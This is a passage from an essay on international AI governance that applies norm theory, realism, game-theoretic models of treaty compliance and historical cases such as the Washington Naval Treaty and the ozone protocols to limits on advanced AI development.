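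A norm's subject also affects how likely it is to spread. According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the link between cause and injury is short. This helps to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, did not. A drone that kills a child without a human decision fits this pattern closely, but a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP does not, because any harm lies several steps away and nobody can photograph it. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubted that such qualities determine whether a norm succeeds. He thought chemical weapons were no crueller than other weapons, and traced the strength of the taboo partly to an older prohibition on poison. On his account, campaigners for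 limits on training might do well to link them to something people already condemn, such as reckless experiments with dangerous germs.

### Enemies, rivals and friends

A cascade can spread a norm among states that otherwise distrust each other. Alexander Wendt asked whether the distrust itself could change. In 1995 he pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than five North Korean ones would, because Americans saw Britain as a friend. His *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) describes three "cultures of anarchy". In a Hobbesian culture, states treat each other as enemies and recognise no limits on violence. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals who may fight over territory or advantage but accept each other's right to exist. In a Kantian culture, they are friends who settle disputes without force and help each other against outsiders. Wendt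 thought Lockean rivalry had prevailed since the seventeenth century, partly because conquest now rarely eliminates a state.

States can follow the rules of any of these cultures because they are forced to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it is right. Wendt called these the three degrees of internalisation, though Finnemore and Sikkink use the word only for something like the third. The degree does not depend on the culture, so two governments can sincerely believe that they are enemies, and a weak state can act as a friend because a strong one forces it to.

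Three governments might stop training a certain kind of model for different reasons. The first fears inspectors, the second expects to gain from its rivals' restraint, and the third thinks no responsible country would build such a model. Their conduct looks the same until conditions change. If the inspectors leave, only the first has a new reason to resume training. If the expected gain from cheating rises sharply, the second has one too, but the third might still hold back in both cases.

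Wendt thought that states could come to identify with one another when they depended on each other, became more alike or faced a common fate, as long as each trusted the others to restrain themselves. Common fate is the most relevant of these conditions for AI, because an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten all governments together. But the threat of nuclear war gave the United States and the Soviet Union a common fate for decades, and it made them more careful but did not make them friends.

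In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues defined a security community as a group whose members have real assurance that they will not fight each other. The members can remain independent, as Norway and Sweden have done since they came close to war over the end of their union in 1905. Deutsch attributed much of the change to communication, because people who trade, travel and work together learn to predict and respond to one another. Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998). In their account, states first cooperate for a practical reason, such as a common enemy, and then build organisations in which officials learn to trust each other. In time the states may develop a common identity. One sign of success is that military staffs no longer prepare for war against the other members.

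A security community would change the payoffs of AI competition by giving members less to fear from one another's lead. Britain has no reason to fear that American companies' better models will help the United States invade it. Members may still cheat for money, as the Airbus dispute between military allies showed. Peace between members may not last, either. In January 2025, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

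A common identity also creates outsiders. Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, use the English School to explain why "AI communities" are forming among states with similar identities. In their account, the United States seeks exclusive cooperation with its allies, China and Russia build their own sphere, and many other countries stand between them. Large technology companies gain leverage because they can move between these groups and play governments off against one another. Ndzendze and Marwala see a precedent in the nineteenth century, when European states judged China by their own "standard of civilisation" and imposed unequal treaties on it. If they are right, norms could be strong within each group but weak between groups, where the dangerous rivalries would be.

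Their chapter is short and illustrates this idea without testing it. They do not compare shared identity with simpler explanations, such as existing military alliances or dependence on the same chip suppliers, which would produce much the same groups. They also use "pluralism" to mean a world of several societies with few norms in common, whereas Bull used it to mean thin rules within one society. In *Review*, published on the website E-International Relations, Arsenault (2023) praises the book's ambition but says that it "only scratches the surface", and finds it striking that the section on constructivism omits identity, norms and contingency. The main example in that section is a telegram from 1870 that helped start the Franco-Prussian War. Arsenault does not discuss the English School chapter separately, but her complaint about a lack of depth fits it too.

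### What a norm does to the payoffs

A norm can change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Suppose that a state which breaks an agreement while its partner keeps it suffers shame or lost standing, which lowers its payoff by n. If both states cheat, neither suffers this loss, since few people blame a state for abandoning a promise the other side has broken.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
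|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 − n |
| **A breaks the promise** | A gets 5 − n, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the two states play repeatedly and each notices a breach at once, restraint is worthwhile when the discount factor d satisfies

d ≥ (5 − n − 3)/(5 − n − 1) = (2 − n)/(4 − n).

Without a norm, d has to be at least 0.5, as before. If n is 1, d only has to be at least one third. A modest norm can therefore sustain an agreement between governments that care less about the future than a treaty alone would require.

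Once n, the strength of the norm, is above 2, the norm has the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of that size and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even in a single round. Restraint is then the better choice only when p, the probability that the partner keeps its promise, is above 1/(n − 1). This means p must be above one in two when n is 3, but only above one in four when n is 5. A stronger norm makes restraint possible with less trust, but both states may still break their promises if they don't trust each other enough.

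Some norms are stronger because they do not depend on what the other side does. An army with such a norm would spare enemy medics even after the enemy had shot its own. The penalty n then applies in the bottom right-hand box too, and if n is above 2, keeping the promise is best whatever the partner does.

The norm in the table helps in a single round only if both states hold it. If cheating reduces A's payoff by 3 but doesn't reduce B's, B will cheat whatever A does. A can predict this, so it cheats too. A scrupulous government facing an unscrupulous one therefore gets the same outcome as two unscrupulous governments would, unless its norm is unconditional, in which case it keeps its promise and gets nothing.

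Internalisation matters when cheating is secret, because the cheater's own officials know about the breach from the first day, and their conscience can deter cheating somewhat as a penalty would. In the earlier case of a breach that stays hidden for four rounds, d had to be at least 0.84. If the cheater suffers a one-time loss of 1 in reputation when its partner finds out, that minimum falls only to about 0.83. If its own officials feel the breach to be wrong, and this lowers its payoff by 1 in each hidden round, the minimum falls to 0.76, as it did with the sanctions in the earlier example.

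Breakout is harder to deter. Suppose the cheater's lead lets it collect 5 in every round from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-time loss would have to exceed 20 to deter this. A loss repeated every round would still only need to be slightly above 2, but a government that had won such a lead might soon persuade itself that it had been right to take it. Norms can therefore help prevent breakout in a way that penalties cannot, but only if they are strong enough before the project starts.

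Some useful rules do not need a norm this strong. In his essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir argues that human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines are "self-enforcing", because each side benefits from them whatever its rival does. An army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. If every useful rule were self-enforcing, states would be in harmony in Keohane's sense and the cost n could be zero. Self-enforcement is plausible for hotlines, but less so for the jammed battlefield drone discussed earlier, where self-interest is not enough and compliance depends on shared norms.

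### How to tell whether a norm exists

Critics argue that this approach is circular. If scholars infer a norm from how states behave, they cannot then use the norm to explain that behaviour. For example, even if no state has let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, the reason could be a norm or simply a well-founded distrust of the machine.

Finnemore and Sikkink reply that researchers should look for evidence of a norm in how governments explain departing from it, rather than in compliance. Governments give these explanations because a norm is a belief about what states ought to do. The United States, for example, explained why it had to keep landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if nobody had objected to landmines. Bull similarly observed that states that break a rule usually try to show that they still accept it. On this approach, a violation can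 be evidence that a norm exists, although it is also evidence that the norm was too weak to prevent it.

The reply answers the charge of circularity but leaves two difficulties. First, governments can give reasons they do not believe, so their public excuses show that they expect disapproval, not that they share the norm. Second, the method works worst for the strongest norms because, as Finnemore and Sikkink themselves note, people seldom discuss a norm they have fully internalised, which leaves researchers little evidence. Records of private meetings can help with both problems because they show whether officials considered an option and why they dropped it, but such records usually stay secret for decades.

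For AI, researchers will have to rely on more immediate signs. Suppose it became public that an army had used a drone that chose a human target on its own. If the government denied it, blamed a malfunction or pleaded an emergency, and countries with no stake in the war condemned it, that would be good evidence of a norm. Advertising the drone's performance and receiving orders from other armies would be good evidence against one, regardless of what those countries' diplomats had said in Geneva.

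## The case that power and interest decide, whatever is signed or believed

Realists, the main sceptics in international relations theory, would pay little attention to what diplomats said about such a drone. They would ask which armies gained from having it and whether anyone was strong enough to stop them. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) gave the best-known version of this argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, partly in answer to Keohane. He used "institutions" to mean much the same as "regimes", and concluded that they have "minimal influence on state behavior".

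Mearsheimer assumed that no authority stands above states, that every state can do others some military harm, that no state can be certain of another's present or future intentions, that all states want to survive, and that they plan for survival rationally, though they sometimes miscalculate. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive. But a government that cannot be sure of its neighbours' intentions, and has nobody to call for help, has reason to fear them and to want more power than they have. Other realists don't draw that last conclusion and think states mostly want to preserve the existing balance of power.

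States still cooperate in this account, and even rivals sign arms control treaties when the terms roughly match their relative power and neither side expects to be cheated. The strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their power. Mearsheimer's example was NATO, which he described as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He wrote that with that threat gone, realists expected NATO either to disappear or to reorganize around the new distribution of power. NATO has since expanded, which fits the second half of the prediction, but most outcomes would have fitted one half or the other.

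Realists make a similar argument about norms. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that dominant countries present their own interests as universal principles. Those with the most to lose from war, for instance, praise peace as a duty for everyone. Realists would suspect the same of a norm against training very large models if the countries promoting it already had such models.

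### Relative gains

Keohane's theory explains how states overcome the fear of cheating. Grieco (1988) replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy inhibits cooperation. As Mearsheimer recounts the argument, they had assumed that each state cares only about its own gains. A state that worries about its security must also care how much its rival gains, because the rival can turn wealth into weapons. Inspectors cannot remove this worry, because it remains even if every state keeps the agreement. Keohane later conceded that he had paid too little attention to how gains are divided.

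The payoffs used earlier can show how much this matters. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of what its rival gets. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3k and mutual breach 1 − k, while cheating a faithful partner is still worth 5, because the partner gets nothing. If a breach comes to light at once, restraint pays when the discount factor d satisfies

d ≥ (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

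When k is 0, d must be at least the familiar 0.5. When k is 0.5, d must be at least 0.78. When k is 1, a state cares only about being ahead, so it gains nothing from a bargain that benefits both sides equally. The minimum d is then 1, so no government that discounts the future at all would keep the agreement.

Scholars dispute how large k is in practice. Mearsheimer cites studies of telecommunications, trade barriers and American policy towards Japanese industry, in which even allies worried more about who gained most than about cheating. He also reports Robert Powell's reply that relative gains matter little when military technology makes attack costly, and Duncan Snidal's reply that they matter less when there are many powers of similar strength, since a state that falls behind one rival can join with others. But Snidal accepted that relative gains remain important between two states, and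 the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that cooperation is more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when the two can be told apart. The second condition is hard for AI to meet, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them.

Institutionalists also asked why governments would keep building institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism for ideological reasons. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this hard to reconcile with realism's dominant role in policy debates. Ruggie (1995) added that American officials after 1945 had institutional aims in NATO and the United Nations as well as a concern for the balance of power. These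 replies show that officials thought institutions were useful, but not that the officials were right. Mearsheimer could point to one of Keohane's own cases, the International Energy Agency. Keohane himself called its response to the 1979 oil crisis a "fiasco", even though its members were friendly democracies.

### When one breach can win

Mearsheimer noted that one betrayal in military affairs might destroy the victim, leaving no later round in which to punish the betrayal. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) makes the same point about AI.

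The earlier discussion of breakout treated the cheater's success as certain. Suppose instead that a breach wins outright with probability q, after which the winner collects 5 in every round. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the other state notices at once and never cooperates again, so the cheater gets 5 in the first round and 1 in all the rest. A state keeps its promise if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5q/(1 − d) + (1 − q)[5 + d/(1 − d)].

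Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d(1 − q), which simplifies to

q ≤ 1 − 1/(2d).

As d approaches 1, the limit on q approaches 0.5. A fully patient government cares only about the long run, where the gamble yields either 5 for ever or 1 for ever. At even odds this averages 3, the same as restraint. A less patient government will choose restraint only if the gamble is less likely to succeed. With d at 0.9, q can be no higher than about 0.44, and with d at 0.6, no higher than 0.17.

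The result also depends on what victory is worth. If it brought the winner 11 per round instead of 5, even a fully patient state would comply only when q was 0.2 or less. Concern for relative gains also lowers the limit, to about 0.22 when victory is again worth 5 and k is one half. A government also has to consider its rival's estimate of q as well as its own. If it expects the rival to try, it gains nothing from its own restraint, however poor it thinks the rival's chances are.

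Restraint also has limits in more elaborate models. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states can limit their arms only as far as a "war constraint" allows, which is roughly the point where attacking becomes better than living in peace. In *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (2023), Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens start by observing that standard repeated-game reasoning predicts more cooperation than history shows, since lasting peace between disarmed states is rare.

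Much of this depends on whether AI could offer a winning lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it could. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into a much shorter time, so that a lead of a year or two might be militarily decisive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slower effects, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured countries that spread new technologies widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented them.

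But Ding's evidence concerns economic growth over decades, and a breakout might need only one military capability for a short time. Aschenbrenner's forecast is untested, since no country has yet had the kind of lead he describes. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which neither pushed Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe nor prevented a Soviet bomb. A state with superior AI would also have to deal with its rival's nuclear missile submarines before it had won. These are good reasons to think q is well below 1, but they don't settle whether it is below 0.5, or below 0.2 if the prize is large.

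### What the main powers want

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that designers of AI treaties are wrong to look for terms that would satisfy everyone, because no major power wants an agreement the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries on AI. China could not lead the effort, because governments that followed it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Inspection would require both powers to expose secrets they increasingly regard as strategic. Middle powers have little leverage, and the leading powers may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

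Leicht adds that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for, and that each change reopens earlier bargains. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once national leaders started to care about it. He therefore expects narrow deals made in a crisis, like the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and wants officials to have short, separable proposals ready.

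The Shenzhen understanding and the planned safety channel are narrow and bilateral, as Leicht would expect. But he thought that Washington wanted nobody to do more on AI, and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" suggests that this preference can change. Realism does not predict when it will, because a government's interest in restraint depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, which the distribution of power does little to explain.

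History offers more support for the realists. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that its members regarded as unreliable, and the leading powers had nuclear bombs instead. The Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people thought they would be useful, but left states free to develop the technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look practical.

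Great powers have restricted other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a club modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible arrangement for AI, because it preserves the leaders' position and reduces the need to inspect them. They warn that it would not be enough if the club's own members kept taking risks to get ahead of each other. A compute cap could make that race worse by holding rivals close to parity. Mearsheimer would dispute little of this except their claim that norms explain much of the restraint shown by countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not.

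### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that will not accept limits might still prevent each other from winning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and rising, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

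In the calculation above, sabotage lowers q. If a project would succeed with probability 0.8 without sabotage, and sabotage stops it with probability s, its chance of success is 0.8(1 − s). That falls to 0.5 when s is 0.375. Sabotage could therefore fail more often than it succeeded and still make restraint worthwhile for a patient government, provided the attacks did not start a war.

Critics doubt that proviso. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under this scheme a state threatens to strike first at a research programme. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that intelligence agencies might miss a real breakthrough,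 which would let a rival win, or mistake ordinary progress for one, which would lead to an unprovoked attack.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before with unclear red lines and imperfect information. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but the act it forbade, a nuclear attack, was unmistakable. Sabotage would work better if both governments agreed in advance which projects were intolerable and which responses to expect. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for them to make the steps of escalation clear to each other. So even this scheme, which relies on power more than any other, needs some shared rules.

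### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, which Emery-Xu and colleagues include in their list of arms control agreements, fits their generalisation poorly. It limited battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful weapons at sea, among the five strongest navies, yet they record it as having no provision for verification.

| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
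|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons each, largely stopped their construction for ten years and barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Realists can explain why the powers signed. Leicht notes that Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Japan was spending about a third of its budget on its navy, and the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, reasoned that a fixed ratio was better than a race against a country with far more industry. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for 60 per cent of the American tonnage instead of the 70 it demanded.

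But Mearsheimer's version of realism does not easily explain the American decision. The United States could probably have built the world's largest fleet, and a state that seeks as much relative power as possible should have done so. Instead it accepted parity with Britain and scrapped ships already under construction, largely because Congress did not want to pay for them. This is easier to explain for realists who think states seek only enough power to be safe.

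The signatories scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap and mostly kept to the battleship limits until the treaty expired. No navy could have won outright with one secret breach, so q was close to zero. The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took about four years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, whereas a hidden AI training run might be over within months.

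Institutionalists can point to cruisers. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the same navies that stopped building battleships began competing in cruisers, until a 1930 treaty in London limited those too. The balance of power was the same for both types of ship, so the rule seems to have made a difference. A realist would answer that governments left the number of cruisers unlimited because they wanted to build them. This is partly right, since Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade, but it does not explain why the powers accepted limits eight years later. The first treaty also settled how to measure a ship's tonnage and when a navy could replace old ships, so governments that wanted to save money did not have to guess at each other's plans.

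Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old size limit. This is the realists' strongest evidence, because Japan left lawfully when the limits no longer suited its plans for Asia. Yet Kato's reasoning still held, because American industry remained far larger and without the limits the United States could outbuild Japan, as it soon did. If Japan had weighed relative power correctly, it would have stayed. Mearsheimer's theory allows for miscalculation, but if the decisive choice has to count as a mistake, explaining why Japan made it requires another theory.

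On an English School reading, the naval treaty was an exercise in great-power management, which in Bull's account lasts only while other states accept the leaders' special position. Many Japanese officers saw the treaty's fleet ratio as a mark of inferior rank. Japan had other reasons for resentment, since the Western powers had refused to put racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919 and a 1924 American law excluded Japanese immigrants. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the London limits in 1930, a nationalist shot him, and opponents of the treaties then drove their supporters out of senior naval posts. Japan left the League in 1933, after the League rejected its conquest of Manchuria. By the time Japan renounced the naval treaty, it was already leaving the society of states that had made the ratio acceptable. Status and ambition are hard to separate, since the officers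 who resented the ratio also wanted a fleet that could keep the United States out of Asia.

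## The case that treaties and norms need each other

The history of the Washington Naval Treaty fits the view that written rules and shared beliefs each do something the other cannot. Navies raced to build cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit, and its limits on battleships did not last after Japan rejected the ratio it set between navies. Scholars who hold this view doubt that governments have to choose between a treaty and a norm. Governments decide how much law to put into an agreement, and they can add more later.

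### Degrees of law

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how legalized an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is the authority states give third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but not binding. The World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property are strong on all three dimensions.

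Delegation can make up for a lack of precision. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and the law works because courts have gradually decided what the phrase covers. Most international agreements have no such court, so each government interprets a vague rule for itself. This is why the conditional AI treaty described earlier depends heavily on trusted auditors.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately defined legalization without reference to how demanding a rule is or whether states obey it. A declaration can be as demanding as a treaty, and a precise rule can be less demanding than a vague one. For example, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly", but not for a limit of 55. Because the definition excludes compliance, researchers can use it to test whether legalization increases compliance.

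The table applies the scheme to two AI agreements and adds the scores that Abbott and colleagues gave two ozone treaties. UNESCO's 193 members adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
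| **UNESCO Recommendation (2021)** | Low | Low, with a few clear prohibitions | Low: UNESCO advises and collects reports |
| **Council of Europe convention (2024)** | High, with large exceptions | Low | Low: a conference of members, but no court |
| **Vienna Convention on ozone (1985)** | High | Low | Low |
| **Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987)** | High | High | Low |

The UNESCO Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is clear enough for others to notice a breach. But most of it leaves the details to governments, and it is not binding. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that fewer than a quarter of the signatories had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and that the rest faced no consequences.

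Once it is in force, the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. But Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that it makes exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a system's release, and that it mostly repeats duties states already had. Much of the AI development that worries other governments falls under those exceptions. The convention has the same scores as the Vienna Convention did in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol added precise limits.

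### Why states start with less law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise this scheme, also studied why states often choose soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reports their conclusion that states tend to use binding law when cooperation would bring large gains and cheating is both tempting and harmful to others. Soft law suits negotiations with many parties, uncertain facts, difficult ratification votes or uneven gains. It is quicker to negotiate, easier to revise and less intrusive on sovereignty. Its defenders add that governments may promise more when they do not have to worry about enforcement.

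By these criteria, a limit on advanced AI needs hard law because the temptation to cheat is strong, but it also suits soft law because nobody knows which systems will prove dangerous. Abbott and Snidal's work suggests dealing with such conflicts in stages. States can agree on a binding framework and add details later, start with a few members and admit more, or turn a non-binding text into a binding one. But Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often the better choice, not just a "way station" to a treaty. Shared standards for testing AI models, which are mostly a matter of coordination, might never need to become binding.

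### Managing breaches

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that treaty advocates place too much faith in penalties for breaking the rules. States help to write the treaties they join and usually mean to keep them. Officials also save time by following a rule instead of working out the national interest for every decision. Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to unclear rules, governments that lacked the means to comply, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy.

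An AI treaty would create compliance problems even among governments acting in good faith. Two governments might disagree about whether several linked training runs count as one. A small country might have nobody able to inspect a data centre. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets a 120-day deadline for moving chips, which even a willing government could miss. Chayes and Chayes would respond to such problems with reports, questions, technical help and persuasion, an approach known as the managerial school. Many developing countries initially failed to report their data under the Montreal Protocol, mainly because they lacked the staff and records, which punishment would not have provided.

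The repeated game described earlier shows what is at stake. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each state and permanent breach is worth 10. Suppose that in each round there is a one-in-ten chance that an honest mistake looks like cheating, and that any suspected breach ends cooperation for good. The value V of the agreement then satisfies

V = 3 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 10),

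which gives about 20.5. Mistakes would destroy nearly half of what the states gain from cooperating. If they investigate first and excuse honest mistakes, they can keep most of this gain. Some cheats will also talk their way out of trouble, but deterrence does not require punishing every breach.

The calculation assumes that a breach does not bring outright victory. Managing violations also takes time. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. After years of complaints, Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The unfinished radar did not change the balance of power in those six years, but a secret training run might. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom also argued in 1996 that states may comply so often because most treaties require little of them.

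### Law that states recognise as law

Chayes and Chayes assumed that governments feel some obligation to obey the treaties they join. In *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010), the Canadian legal scholars Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope tried to explain where this sense of obligation comes from. In their account, it requires more than signing and ratifying a treaty. States must already share some understanding of the problem and of what kind of rule would be reasonable. The rule must then meet standards they took from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller: it should be public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey, and officials must apply it as written. Finally, states must keep using the rule to justify themselves and criticise others, or it will lose its force.

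Brunnée and Toope argue that governments without a common identity, even ones that distrust each other, can share a narrow understanding, such as the belief that nobody should test nuclear weapons in the air. Working with a rule can deepen that understanding. Treaties help norms in this way by giving officials a text to argue about and regular meetings at which to do so. Abbott and colleagues note that once a rule is legally binding, a government can no longer defend itself only by saying that the rule does not suit its interests.

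Parts of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted may not meet these standards. Only the United States and China could block inspections of their own sites, so officials would apply the same rule differently to different countries. The other countries might obey under pressure, but by Fuller's standards they would have less reason to feel bound. A cap that a technical body tightened at short notice could also fail the test of stability.

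It is hard to know when an understanding is shared. Nearly every government condemns torture, yet many practise it. Brunnée and Toope conclude that the formal ban has weak support in practice. A sceptic could object that this reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any broken rule to a weak shared understanding.

### How the ozone treaties hardened

The ozone treaties are the most successful example of this sequence. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays and wanted other governments to do the same, but the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity that its industry could easily meet.

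The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required little more than research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures". It also created a secretariat and a regular conference that could adopt protocols, and a separate resolution called for new talks on CFCs, with 1987 as the target for an agreement. When British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica two months later, the convention had not reduced CFCs, but governments already had a forum and a target date for a decision.

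The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added precise limits. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century, and it gave developing countries ten more years. Members could vote to speed up the cuts, and the new dates would bind all of them without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of these gases in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

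Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. Suppose a country saves 2 in adjustment costs by staying out but would lose 5 if all its trade in these goods stopped. If members account for a share m of that trade, staying out costs it 5m, so joining is better once m is above 0.4. Such rules are weak until enough countries join, so it helped that the protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

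China and India had large domestic markets and expected to need many more refrigerators, so the threat to trade mattered less to them. In 1990 the protocol's members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The protocol delegated little authority at first, but its members later set up a committee to deal with breaches. When Russia and some of its neighbours admitted in 1995 that they would miss the 1996 deadline, the committee recommended financial help in return for a new timetable and limits on exports. Russia ended its production of CFCs a few years later. This approach is consistent with Chayes and Chayes's account, although the limits on exports added some pressure.

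CFCs were an easier problem than advanced AI. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes, and secretly making CFCs would not have given any country a decisive military advantage. Starting with a framework convention also does not always lead quickly to further agreements. The Montreal Protocol took effect within months of the Vienna Convention, but Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention.

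### Designs for AI

Villalobos and Maas propose a similar framework convention for AI, which they define as a treaty that begins with general duties and leaves later protocols to specify them. Their main argument is that without a common framework, the United States and its allies would likely write one set of rules, mostly about the safety of AI models, while China would lead poorer countries towards another that stresses sharing the benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects and leave the hardest questions for later.

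Villalobos and Maas accept that this might take too long. Some governments would treat the vague minimum as all they had to do. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states turn to a framework when they are deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be difficult too. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid convention, with detailed rules wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, regulating shipments in detail but leaving liability for a later protocol. Their AI convention would also list the protocols that members had to negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and could make market access depend on compliance.

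The hybrid design depends on how much states agree. Villalobos and Maas suggest it might ban advanced systems that can plan far ahead or that people could easily misuse. But many companies want to build systems that plan, because these can do more useful work, and "easily" is vague without an agreed test. States might more readily accept a duty to report serious accidents, and the reports would give them evidence for later rules.

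The Carnegie Endowment expects a regime complex with no single convention at its centre, although some commitments within it might become binding over time. Carnegie treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers there produced extreme fragmentation. To avoid this, it wants countries to negotiate common principles at the start. These shared norms would then partly substitute for a central authority.

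Roberts and colleagues think a weak regime complex for AI already exists and that governments should strengthen it before creating new bodies. In 2024 its parts were loosely connected. All G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, for example, but the EU moved to ban facial recognition while China allowed systems that identify people's ethnicity. Several standards bodies worked on the same issues, so companies could choose the one they preferred. Roberts and colleagues recommend a clearer division of work and a common source of expert advice. The OECD could provide that advice for now, ideally at the request of the G20, which has already relied on the OECD for international tax rules. They admit that some countries might ignore advice from a mainly European organisation.

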